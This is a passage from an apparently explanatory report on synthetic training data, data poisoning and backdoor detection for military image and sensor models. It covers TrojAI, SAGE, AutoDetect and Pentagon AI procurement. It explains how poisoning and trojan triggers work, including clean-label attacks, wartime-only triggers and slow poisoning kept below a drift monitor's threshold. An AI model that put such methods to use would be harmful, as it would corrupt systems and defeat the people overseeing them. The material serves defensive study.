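The formula also needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. Mohamed and Huang use a neural network that estimates distance from a single image. Earlier methods often relied on laser scanners, whose limited range could leave distant hills and sky clear in an otherwise foggy image.

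*A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) applies the same formula at three levels, the heaviest with visibility of 300 to 500 metres. This moves nothing in the image, so the existing boxes still fit. But at 300 metres' visibility, a tank 500 metres away would differ from the bank behind it by about half a brightness step or less, under either definition. A camera that stores brightness in whole steps would record practically nothing of the tank, but the inherited box would remain. A detector trained on many such frames would learn to guess from the surroundings. A designer can avoid this by calculating the remaining contrast and removing or re-marking any box where it is too low.

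The formula also usually assumes one value of A for the whole image, which generally holds only in daytime. *SynFog* (2024) adds that the formula ignores light reflected into the fog from the scene, and that noise becomes more prominent in thick fog when software stretches the contrast. Some simulators make the fog patchy with random patterns, because real fog is seldom even.

### Why infrared needs different numbers

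In a thermal image, J is mostly heat that the objects emit, and the fog's contribution A comes mainly from the warmth of the air and droplets instead of daylight. β also changes, because it depends on droplet size relative to wavelength. Long-wave infrared often passes through thin haze much better than visible light, but this advantage can largely disappear in thick fog with large droplets. The 14 percent figure therefore does not apply to the infrared detector from the desert trials.

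The difference between the tank and the bank is still (J₁ − J₂)t. If both radiate equally, J₁ − J₂ is zero and the tank is invisible even in clear air. A thermal simulator therefore has to get the temperatures right before it adds any fog. A colour photograph cannot supply those temperatures or the thermal history that produced them, which Fokkinga and colleagues call an open problem for software that converts colour images to infrared.

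Many thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically, so one hot exhaust can change the shade of everything else in the frame. A designer who adds fog to a finished thermal image alters values the camera has already adjusted. It would be more accurate to add the fog to the raw heat measurements and then simulate the camera's adjustment.

### Generating whole images

A diffusion model can create a picture without a 3D scene or an original photograph. During training, software adds random noise to photographs in many small steps until almost only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes what the network predicts, while a text description steers the result.

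General diffusion models are trained on few images of military vehicles, so they may generate a plausible armoured car that matches no real type. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, a TNO paper, addresses this with a small add-on for each of 15 vehicle types, trained on only 8 or 24 real photographs per type. A language model wrote varied scene descriptions, and each add-on produced 150 images.

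The vehicle type in each label came from the add-on, so an image from the T-90 add-on was labelled "T-90" whatever it showed. The box in the label came from another AI model, which searched the image for a "military vehicle". The researchers looked over the results and found that the boxes fitted well.

They also tried combining rendering with diffusion. They rendered a 3D vehicle, reduced the image to its outlines and had the diffusion model fill in the surfaces and surroundings. The outlines fixed the vehicle's pose and position, so the bounding box from the rendering still applied. Outlines give a designer much firmer control than a phrase such as "seen from the left".

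Generated images need checking because a detector may learn their faults. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* used about 1,000 text descriptions to generate images and discarded those with obvious errors, but kept some showing tanks without a main gun because flawless images were hard to get.

### Camouflage and decoys

Fog hides a vehicle by accident. Camouflage and decoys are an opponent's choice, so a designer has to imagine what the opponent might do.

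Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, started from 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. They used image-editing models to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Each edited image kept the vehicle type of the original. Another model drew new bounding boxes, and the researchers corrected them by eye. They also tested the effect of removing faulty edits, such as one that enlarged a vehicle's barrel and another that erased the barrel.

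Written instructions worked well for branches and nets but poorly for multi-spectral camouflage, probably because general image collections contain little of it. The team therefore fine-tuned one editing model on examples. This required pictures of the same vehicle with and without the covering, which did not exist, so the researchers took 14 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles and had the software remove the camouflage. Each pair then had a synthetic "before" image and a real "after" image. The team used only colour photographs, so the method reproduces how the covering looks but not its effect on a heat signature.

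Heat is often the best way to tell a decoy from a real tank. A good dummy has the outline of a T-72 but seldom the heat pattern of one that has just been driven. A designer can render the same 3D shape twice in a thermal renderer, once with a realistic heat pattern and once with a wrong one, such as even warmth over the whole hull. The images labeled "tank" and "decoy" then differ only in their heat patterns.

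Domain randomisation can prevent the model from learning this. If the designer gives real tanks a random glow, as Liiv and colleagues did with drones, the heat pattern stops being informative and the model learns to ignore it. The designer should vary a real tank's heat only within the range that its engine, the weather and the time since it was last driven could produce.

A deceptive image may also show an object that never existed. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how an opponent could generate pictures of HIMARS rocket launchers at chosen places without deploying physical decoys. Generation methods that fix the object's outline reduce errors that reveal a fake, such as a wrong number of axles. Training examples of this kind need one label for what the picture shows and another for whether a camera took it, because a detector trained on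 generated launchers with only the label "launcher" in effect learns to accept forgeries as real.

### False signals and conflicting reports

The same approach works for data other than images. A designer simulates one situation, works out what each sensor would report, and then corrupts some of the reports. The simulation keeps the true version, which supplies the labels.

Satellite-navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a receiver. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver reports a wrong position while appearing to work normally. In a simulated drone flight, the motion sensors follow the true path while the receiver's output goes blank or drifts away from it. Labelling each second "normal", "jammed" or "spoofed" trains a model to detect when the two sources disagree. The set should also include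 signal losses with ordinary causes, such as a broken antenna or a steep valley, or the model will learn to treat every lost signal as enemy action. Training data for radio links needs the same mixture of jamming and ordinary faults.

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a crew or an outsider can falsify the broadcast. A designer can take recorded tracks, change some of the reported positions and leave the matching radar tracks as they were. The labels on the altered examples are reliable, but those on the "normal" examples may not be, because the original recordings might contain undetected false positions.

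Synthetic text reports need a simulated operation to describe. *Leveraging Synthetic Data Generation for Military Decision Support Enhancement* (Bruzzone, Battista and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which software agents represent units and commanders and act on the information available to them. Many such simulators already exist for planning and staff training, and Heslinga and colleagues point to NATO's Modelling and Simulation Group as a large source of material on them. If the simulation's log shows that six tanks crossed a bridge at dawn, a language model can write an accurate report, a report from an observer who counted four, and a report presented as an opponent's forgery, which says the bridge was empty.

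The evidence can support labeling the third report "contradicts the log", but not "forged". An honest observer on the wrong road might have written the same words, and a model that sees only the text cannot learn the writer's intention from it. The label "forged" makes sense only if the example also includes something that reveals the forgery, such as the channel through which the report arrived.

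### What each label teaches

If a synthetic image of a dummy T-72 is labeled "vehicle", the detector learns to identify a tank by its outline alone and will report the next dummy as a tank. Labeling the image "decoy" means that training favors features that distinguish the dummy from a real tank, such as the missing engine heat.

Another option is to draw no box around the decoy, making it a hard negative, an example that resembles the target but should not count as one. Liiv and colleagues used birds this way because they look like small drones. This suits birds, since an operator rarely needs to know about them. But a decoy's position may reveal what the opponent wants to protect, and a detector that has learned to ignore decoys will not report it.

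The "decoy" label causes trouble when the image does not show the difference. Take 100 images of distant, blurred shapes, of which 70 are tanks and 30 are decoys, and suppose nothing in the pixels separates them. The detector has to give them all the same probability p of being a tank. With the usual penalty, the total is

−70 ln p − 30 ln(1−p),

which is smallest at p = 0.7. The detector has learned nothing about decoys here except how many the designer put in, and in the field it will report 70 percent confidence whatever the real proportion is.

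The label "uncertain" can prevent this if the designer applies it by a consistent rule. For example, the designer can render the tank and the decoy with identical settings and compare the images. If they differ by less than the sensor's noise, both get the label "uncertain". Otherwise, each gets its own label. The detector then learns to recognise views that are too poor for a decision, and can pass them to a person or another sensor. If the designer instead labels every decoy "uncertain", including obvious ones, the detector will return "uncertain" for cases it could have classified. The record should keep the ground truth separately so that a later team with a better sensor can relabel the images.

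Labels can also be fractions. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a technique that blends two images and weights their labels in the same ratio, such as 70 to 30. A designer could likewise label an ambiguous shape "0.7 vehicle, 0.3 decoy", but would need some basis for those numbers.

### Choosing which gaps to fill

There are too many possible conditions to generate them all, so designers need a way to find the ones that matter. Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend using synthetic data for this. The designer renders the same T-72 many times, changing only the fog, and notes where the detector starts to miss it, then does the same with netting, distance or glare. Because everything else stays fixed, any change in the detector's score must come from that one factor. The result still depends on how accurate the simulation is, and Hofmeijer and colleagues report that researchers have used synthetic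 data much less for this purpose than for training.

Heslinga and colleagues started with a varied training set and reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by using 4 panoramas instead of 100 or 3 distances instead of the full range. Every reduction lowered the score on real photographs, so each of these kinds of variation helped.

A detector's weakness matters more when the condition that causes it is common. Suppose fog affects 5 percent of the vehicles on a mission and raises the miss rate by 40 percentage points, while netting affects 30 percent and raises it by 10 points. Fog then causes two extra misses per 100 vehicles, and netting causes three. Netting would take priority unless a miss in fog is more dangerous or fog is much easier to add. The work required can easily change the order. Heslinga and colleagues note that new viewing angles are easy to simulate, while new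 types of camouflage can take a lot of work.

Designers also disagree about whether synthetic data should cover a wide range of conditions or match a particular place. Heslinga and colleagues report a sonar test that favours the second approach. Classifiers trained on simulated targets in the waters where they would be tested did better than classifiers trained only on other waters, and those trained on both did slightly better still. The test waters were also simulated, so their conditions were known precisely. A navy that can measure the local water before a mission may be in a similar position, but an army that does not know where it will fight has more reason to train on a wide range of conditions.

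### How often rare conditions should appear

If fog appears in one frame out of a thousand, it contributes only a thousandth of the average penalty, so training will do little to improve performance in fog. Designers therefore include rare conditions in training data more often than they occur. Stein and colleagues tested several proportions of synthetic images by keeping the same 1,080 edited images and varying how often they repeated the 360 originals. Each original appeared nine times when a quarter of the training examples were synthetic, and three times when half were.

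A share of one quarter worked best overall. When the team used the fine-tuned editor and raised the share to half, the score on multi-spectral camouflage rose from 76.5 to 79.8, but the score across all the camouflaged images fell from 67.5 to 64.9. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and only 69 test images showed multi-spectral camouflage. The experiment suggests that too much of one condition can hurt the others, but the best share for another detector could be quite different.

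Variety within a condition can matter as much as its share of the training set. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on driving images with synthetic fog and found that a mixture of fog densities worked about as well as a single density with a third more images.

A detector trained on too many decoys will overestimate the chance that an object is a decoy, because it also learns how common decoys are in its training data. Suppose half of the tank-like objects in training are decoys, but only one in ten is in the field. If the detector gives an object an 80 percent chance of being a decoy, the odds are 4 to 1. The odds of a decoy were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 9 in the field, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. An operator who trusted the uncorrected figure would dismiss many real tanks. The correction is simple, but it requires an estimate of the share of decoys in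 the field, which the opponent can change quickly.

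## The case for assuming that some poisoned data gets through

A signed record cannot show that an authorised analyst applied a false label, and adding synthetic images to an archive does not clean the footage already there. Many security researchers therefore assume that some poisoned data will reach the model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), takes this view furthest. It advises agencies to make the same assumption and to plan how they will operate when they cannot tell whether a model is sound.

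Agencies often adapt public AI models, so an opponent who poisons a widely used public dataset can influence a classified system without breaking into any network. An opponent can also choose a trigger that occurs only in wartime, such as a particular pattern of interference, so peacetime tests would never include it.

Hershkovitz adds that many leading detectors do little better than chance when less than 1 percent of the data is poisoned, but this claim is too broad because the study cited for it concerns AI systems that write program code. For images, detection results range from near-total failure to near-complete success and depend heavily on what the defender already knows.

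### Screening for outliers

The simplest way to clean a training set is to look for examples that don't fit in. Screening software converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then flags images whose numbers are far from those of other images with the same label. If someone has relabelled an image of a T-72 as a pickup truck, its numbers still resemble those of tank images, so the software can catch it. This screening takes little computation and works well against crude attacks.

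It works much less well against clean-label attacks, in which the opponent slightly alters an image but keeps its correct label. An altered picture of a pickup truck still looks like a pickup truck to a person, but the network represents it much as it represents a particular tank, so the trained model may classify that tank as a truck. People rarely notice the alterations. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of such images.

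Han and colleagues compared several screening methods on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, after poisoning 500 of them. One method, EPIC, drops images that affect training differently from the others. Against one attack, it discarded about 20,000 images but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. The attack then seldom worked, but the model's accuracy fell from about 95 to 88 percent. Another method, Deep k-NN, compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. It removed only 205 to 406 images and caught an average of 19 to 219 poisons, depending on the attack.

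Discarding two-fifths of the data would be especially harmful in a military archive, where the images least like the rest may be the only ones of a tank in snow or under netting. Baracaldo and colleagues' source-by-source filter can also discard images of rare conditions.

### Comparing images with a few verified examples

Most defences that use verified data need a hundred or more confirmed clean images. SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, instead uses a few clean images and a few confirmed poisons. For CIFAR-10 it uses 22 images, with two clean ones from each class and two poisons.

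Training a network on 22 images would be hopeless, so the researchers trained one on a separate public collection. It turns each image into 256 numbers and places images of the same class close together. SAGE uses this network, unchanged, to measure the similarity sⱼ between a suspect image and each verified image j. The suspect's score is a weighted average:

g = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ).

Here gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the suspect if g is 0.5 or more.

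Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then counts exp(13 × 0.3) ≈ 49 times as much as each clean image, so g = 98/118 ≈ 0.83 and the image is removed. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, each poison would count only 3.7 times as much as each clean image, so g would be about 0.27 and the image would be kept.

Han and colleagues first tested three clean-label attacks without triggers, each designed to make the model misread one chosen image. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials. SAGE removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35 to 51 percent were clean. That protection is worth the small loss of at most 2 percent of the archive.

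The method did less well in other tests. On a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 percent. In four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the triggers still worked 13 to 46 percent of the time with SAGE, compared with about 90 to 94 percent without a defence. A rival method, FLARE, lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, but its models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

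The hardest requirement to meet may be the two confirmed poisons. If one image in a hundred is poisoned, an expert who checks images at random will have to check about 200 on average to find two, even if the expert never misses one. The researchers also took both poisons from the class that the attacker had altered, and a real defender might not know which class that is. SAGE is therefore better suited to an investigation that has already found some poison than to a first inspection.

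When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random rather than balancing them across classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of roughly 200. They did not test SAGE with mistakes in the verified set or against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another. They used only ordinary photographs, so SAGE's performance on infrared or radar images is unknown.

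### Looking for patches on military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO tested poisoning and its detection on military images. They collected 1,456 public pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They then added a small coloured square and the false label "military truck" to some training images, aiming to make the trained detector see a truck wherever the square appeared. The attack was weak unless a large share of the images was poisoned, but the team also used the squares to test detection methods.

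Their detection method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds familiar textures well and strange ones badly. AutoDetect measures the error at each pixel, averages it over every 25-by-25-pixel square in a 320-by-320 image, and flags the image if the worst square's error is unusually high compared with errors on clean images. The team needed only 99 military images to learn what errors were normal.

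The results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on two civilian sets. On the military images, PAD, an existing method for finding patches, scored 0.902, and a method for spotting faults in factory products scored only 0.538.

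How well AutoDetect works depends heavily on the size of the patch. On one of the civilian sets, the AUC fell to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide and to 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide, because a small patch barely changes the average over a larger square. Smaller squares helped with small patches, but the defender has to guess the size in advance. Low-contrast patches were also harder to find.

Liezenga and colleagues added their patches digitally rather than photographing them on real vehicles. They expect AutoDetect to have little success against attacks that use no patch, which include the clean-label alterations that SAGE targets. They also did not retrain the detector after removing the flagged images, so the study measures how well AutoDetect finds patches but not how much safer it makes the final model.

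### Limiting the damage during training

A developer can also train in a way that tolerates some undetected poison. Hershkovitz describes ensembles, in which several models learn from different parts of the data and vote on the answer. Suppose 25 models each train on a separate part of an archive that contains five poisoned frames. Those frames can corrupt at most five models. If the models would otherwise vote 20 to 5 for "tank", five changed votes make it 15 to 10, and the ensemble's answer is still "tank".

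Unlike any filter, this protection works whatever the poison looks like. However, each model trains on only a twenty-fifth of the archive. This is a serious drawback when the archive has only a few hundred images of an enemy vehicle, and the models may agree less often as a result.

### Searching a finished model

IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models whose training data the buyer cannot see. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to look for a backdoor in such a model.

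Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The software takes clean images x of pickup trucks, pastes a pattern onto them to get x′, and adjusts the pattern step by step until the model calls them tanks. In a common version, it minimises

L(f(x′, w), "tank") + λ|m|,

where |m| is the size of the pattern and λ sets how strongly the search favours small ones. The first term falls as the model becomes more certain that the trucks are tanks. Almost any model will give the wrong answer if the pattern covers enough of the image, so the warning sign is an unusually small pattern that works on nearly every truck.

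The search is slow because the defender doesn't know which labels the attacker chose. With 15 vehicle types, there are 15 × 14 = 210 ways to make a model mistake one type for another. K-Arm, one of the programme's methods, starts with the labels that look most promising and moves between them as the search progresses. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with methods that work through every label.

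Weight analysis needs no images. The software computes statistics of the model's weights, such as their extremes and spread, and a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models uses them to predict whether the model has a backdoor. The method is fast and works best on small models. In a large network with spare capacity, a backdoor changes the weights so little that the change can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

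A third approach is possible if the defender has data that contains the trigger. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Norway's defence research establishment for a model that detects cyberattacks. In the experiments, a chosen value in one field of the network traffic made the model treat malicious traffic as harmless.

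One detection method calculates how much each input in a record contributed to the model's answer, then groups records with similar contributions. Records that contain an attacker's trigger tend to form their own group, because the same input dominates all of them. An analyst inspects that input and decides whether the pattern is malicious. The method worked even when only 1 percent of the records contained the trigger. It would miss a wartime trigger that appears nowhere in the available data.

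### How TrojAI tested the detectors

TrojAI began in 2020 and produced 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them with trojans. In each round, the American standards institute NIST released some models for research teams to study and kept the others on its own machines. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand. NIST used a further hidden set to check whether a detector had become too closely adapted to the test.

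The first rounds used small networks that classified synthetic pictures of traffic signs, with coloured polygons as triggers. Later triggers worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour, and some tinted the whole image like a photo filter. The object-detection rounds were the closest to the infrared detector. In those rounds, a trigger could make a model mislabel an object, misplace its bounding box or miss it. The programme also covered text, simulated agents, cybersecurity and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

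NIST trained models from scratch where it could, so that clean and poisoned models would not share nearly identical weights. It also gave teams fewer example models to learn from over time. In some rounds, they got only one clean and one poisoned model, which is closer to what a real buyer would have.

Some of the best results that Reese and colleagues report are close to perfect:

| Models tested | How the detector worked | AUC |
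|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents in a simple grid world | Measured how small changes in the input affected the agent's choices | 0.99, and 0.98 in a varied version of the world without retuning |
| Detectors of malicious PDF files | Measured which inputs drove the answer | Up to 0.99 |
| Models that answer questions about images | Searched for a visual and a text trigger together | 0.92, up from 0.60 |
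| Language models, first round | Looked for unusually well-memorised phrases | 1.00 |

These figures should be read with some care, because the image-and-question test came from a separate public benchmark and the perfect score for language models covered just 12 hidden models. Those models had learned their triggers word for word, and would often complete a trigger phrase when given its first word. The organisers then made the task harder by training models to answer a question correctly and then shift into an advertisement for an invented product. The wording of the advertisement varied, so there was no fixed response to look for.

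Methods that succeeded in one field also transferred poorly to others. Teams had to do considerable extra work to adapt a method from images to text, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. But they regard the traditional methods as obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

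### Flaws that resemble backdoors

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A model can learn shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as linking cows with grass. These shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, can behave much like planted triggers. Shaya's radar network had learned a similar shortcut and could identify vehicles from the ground around them.

One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, tries to separate the two kinds. Suppose trigger inversion finds a pattern that makes a model classify trucks as tanks. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that normally distinguish trucks from tanks and checks whether the pattern acts on them. A pattern that resembles a gun barrel probably exploits a real difference between the classes, while one that acts on unrelated features is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41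 percent.

Whether a flaw was planted or learned by accident matters less to a buyer than to an investigator. An enemy who discovers that an infrared detector classifies a patch of warm canvas as a truck can exploit the flaw either way. But a ministry that mistakes an accidental shortcut for sabotage may blame an innocent supplier.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. In an invented example, a ministry scans 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 has a backdoor. The detector catches 90 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

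90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent.

In a test set where half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUC does not reflect this difference, because it does not depend on how common backdoors are.

The same arithmetic applies to training images. SAGE wrongly flagged about 1 percent or less of the clean images, but poisons made up just 1 percent of the set, so up to half of the images it removed were clean.

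In the invented example, passing the scan is quite reassuring. Only 10 of the 9,415 models without an alarm have backdoors, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. The 1 in 940 figure holds only if the real backdoors resemble the ones the ministry used to measure its 90 percent detection rate.

A second scan of the flagged models could help. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the backdoored models and about 25 of the clean ones, so roughly 77 percent of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. In practice, a natural trojan could easily fool both detectors, so the gain would be smaller.

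The main drawback of assuming contamination is that commanders may lose confidence in sound systems. Hershkovitz warns that suspicion alone can lead them to slow their decisions, overrule sound systems or abandon them. If five out of six alarms are false, an opponent may be able to cause that loss of confidence without poisoning any data.

### Repairing a suspect model

Throwing away every flagged model would be wasteful, so TrojAI later added rounds on repairing them. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on verified data in the hope that the hidden behaviour fades. In distillation, a teacher network guides a student network on clean images, so the student learns the normal behaviour without the trigger. Reese and colleagues cite a version of distillation that needed only 5 percent of the clean training data.

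A harsher method, SEAM, first trains the model on clean images with random labels, which makes it forget both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Høyheim and colleagues avoid retraining by removing the connections that carry the suspicious input into the network when the trigger is present. They report that this eliminated the backdoor without harming normal performance, but their network had only about 10,500 weights, compared with seven million in Safdar and colleagues' infrared detector.

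TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate) × (share of normal accuracy kept).

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 90 to 9 percent and the model's accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. For a model that never had a trojan, the first factor, the proportional drop in the trigger's success rate, counts as 1.

The best image result, 0.97, came from an additional network that corrects the model's internal signals by comparing them with those from 300 reference images. A simple method that removed weights scored 0.52. The team trained the additional network on 288 models, half of them trojaned, using both clean and poisoned examples. A military buyer would seldom have such a collection. In a related test, reference images from the wrong field raised the trigger's remaining success rate from about 18 to 29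 percent.

For language models, the best fidelity was about 0.52. Even that may overstate how well the method works, because clean models score 1 if left unchanged. If half the models in that round were clean, as in the programme overall, a repair that changed nothing would average 0.5.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan remains an unsolved problem. A repair can weaken the trojan, but nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterwards, and repairing a model that was already clean may make it worse. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy, but only an organisation that has such data can use it.

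### Attacking the whole system

Since no scan or repair gives certainty, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up dedicated red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, created a programme for this purpose called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It is meant to build a team that can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, using attacks that include data poisoning and physical patches.

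Such a test covers more than TrojAI's scans of model files do. For the infrared detector, it could include the real camera, the drone's movement and the operator who sees the result. A trigger that works on a digital image may fail on a vehicle in the rain, and a second sensor may expose the error before anyone acts on it. But a red team can only try the triggers it thinks of, so a system that survives its attacks could still have a backdoor.

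### Telling drift from an attack

Monitoring has to continue once a model is in use, because conditions change and armies retrain on new footage. Drift is a gradual mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *AI Data Security*, by NSA and its partners, offers the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests a poisoning attack.

The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but a patient attacker could defeat it. Suppose an army compares the infrared detector's miss rate each month with the previous month's and investigates any rise of 2 percentage points or more. Poison that adds half a point a month would never trigger an investigation, although the miss rate would rise by 6 points in a year. Hershkovitz expects attackers to exploit this in systems that plan supplies and maintenance, where slow losses of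 efficiency look like ordinary drift.

Abrupt changes can also have innocent causes. The first snowfall, a camera update or an enemy unit arriving with new camouflage netting could each raise the miss rate within a day.

Comparing each month with a fixed starting point would flag the slow attack in the fourth month, but it would also flag a normal change of season. To tell them apart, the army can keep a sealed set of verified images and run both the original model and the latest retrained version on it. If only the weather has changed, the original model will score the same on the sealed images as before. If the retrained version scores worse, something in the new training data has probably changed the model, and the army can use the provenance record to find which frames to examine.

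This comparison cannot show whether someone added the harmful frames maliciously or just chose them badly. It would also miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the sealed images.

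## The case for speed, and the case against untraceable models

Keeping records, building simulated scenes and testing for backdoors all take time, and records also require suppliers to disclose information about their products. Pentagon leaders argue that an army that moves too slowly will lose to a faster one. Critics of commercial AI answer that a model with undocumented training data should not be used to choose targets, even if it is available sooner.

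### Why the Pentagon puts speed first

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, wrote in its January 2026 strategy that "speed wins." He told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A model is imperfectly aligned when it does not quite do what its users intend.

He wants to open up data because he believes the records of two decades of American operations give the United States an advantage no other military can copy. The records provide no advantage if developers cannot use them, so any office that refuses a data request from the CDAO, such as a unit with infrared footage of captured tanks, must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.

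Some of the secrecy that slows developers is a mistake. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He ordered a trial of AI tools for classification. An earlier Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

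Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Courtney points out that approval to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. If a supplier releases a model every two months and approval takes four, two newer versions will be out by the time troops get the first. Hegseth's remedy is a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. His list of possible barriers includes testing, certification and limits on data sharing. The signing and logging practices that NSA and its partners recommend are voluntary, so the board would not need to waive them.

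The strategy does not estimate the effects of delay, and the best public figures come from office work. The department told Congress that nine writers at an Army corps used its GenAI.mil platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reports the example and notes that the platform handles only unclassified work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official claimed to have done in 20 minutes on a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents or use the tool inside an inbox, and did not mention provenance checks.

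These examples make a good case for faster access to office tools, but they provide little evidence on whether a targeting model would benefit from skipping a check of its training data. The department has also kept some checks. A former defence official said that DISA and the NSA take part in security testing before a model joins GenAI.mil, according to Military Times.

Parts of the January agenda even call for better records. One of the three memoranda issued that day reorganised the Advana data platform, partly so that the department could pass its financial audits. Holland & Knight expects this to increase demand for data provenance and traceable AI-assisted decisions. The firm also warns suppliers that they will have to reveal enough about their interfaces for other companies to connect to their products, and advises them to protect their core models and trade secrets. Suppliers may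 therefore resist some of the speed agenda too.

### The Army's AI bill of materials

The Army had already learned how strongly suppliers feel about disclosure. In 2023 it proposed that contractors provide an AI bill of materials, modelled on the ingredient lists that security agencies recommend for ordinary software. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, raised the idea at a conference in Philadelphia and again in August at one in Augusta, Georgia. He called the lists "critical for us" but asked companies for their views, because they might look at what the Army wanted and reply, "That's basically RIP." Demarest reported for the trade outlet C4ISRNET that Bang promised the Army did not want companies' intellectual property and would not reverse engineer it to put them out of business.

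The Army office for intelligence and electronic warfare described the planned contents in a request for information. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, from a security company, lists three parts:

- a list of the software used to build and validate the model
- a description of the model, including its architecture, training data, intended use and hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training)
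- the lineage and pedigree of the data used to create it

The Army could have learned from the second and third parts whether the supplier of an infrared detector started from an existing model, and what images that model and the detector were trained on.

Trail of Bits supported the idea but thought the list left out too much. The list would not show whether an attacker had controlled the order in which the model received its training data, which can be a form of poisoning even if every example is sound. The company wanted it to cover labels, labelling procedures, changes to the data and specialised hardware. It also pointed out that a contractor who builds a product on someone else's hosted model may not control the stages the list is supposed to describe. Practical tools for tracing lineage automatically were "still years away". Some suppliers would have struggled to complete the third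 part even if they had been willing to reveal everything.

The Army gave up the plan in 2024. Bang told reporters that it would instead ask for an "AI summary card", which he compared to a baseball card with certain statistics about the algorithm. The card would be less detailed and less threatening to companies' intellectual property. Breaking Defense attributed the change to an industry outcry. Bang said that the Army had only wanted to understand the security risks, and that companies' feedback had changed its thinking.

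Bang was still worried about poisoned data and trojans. He proposed instead to bring outside models into Project Linchpin, an environment the Army controls, and validate them there or retrain them on military data. The Army had already given Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat contracts worth up to $2 million in total to develop vetting tools. Bang did not think the Army could avoid commercial models, because he believed industry would always be better at developing algorithms.

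This approach moves much of the work from the supplier to the Army, and TrojAI's organisers found that retraining may leave a trojan in place. A summary card also helps less after an incident. If investigators found poisoned data in a public image collection, an army with only accuracy figures could not look up which detectors were trained on it, and would have to ask every supplier and trust the answers.

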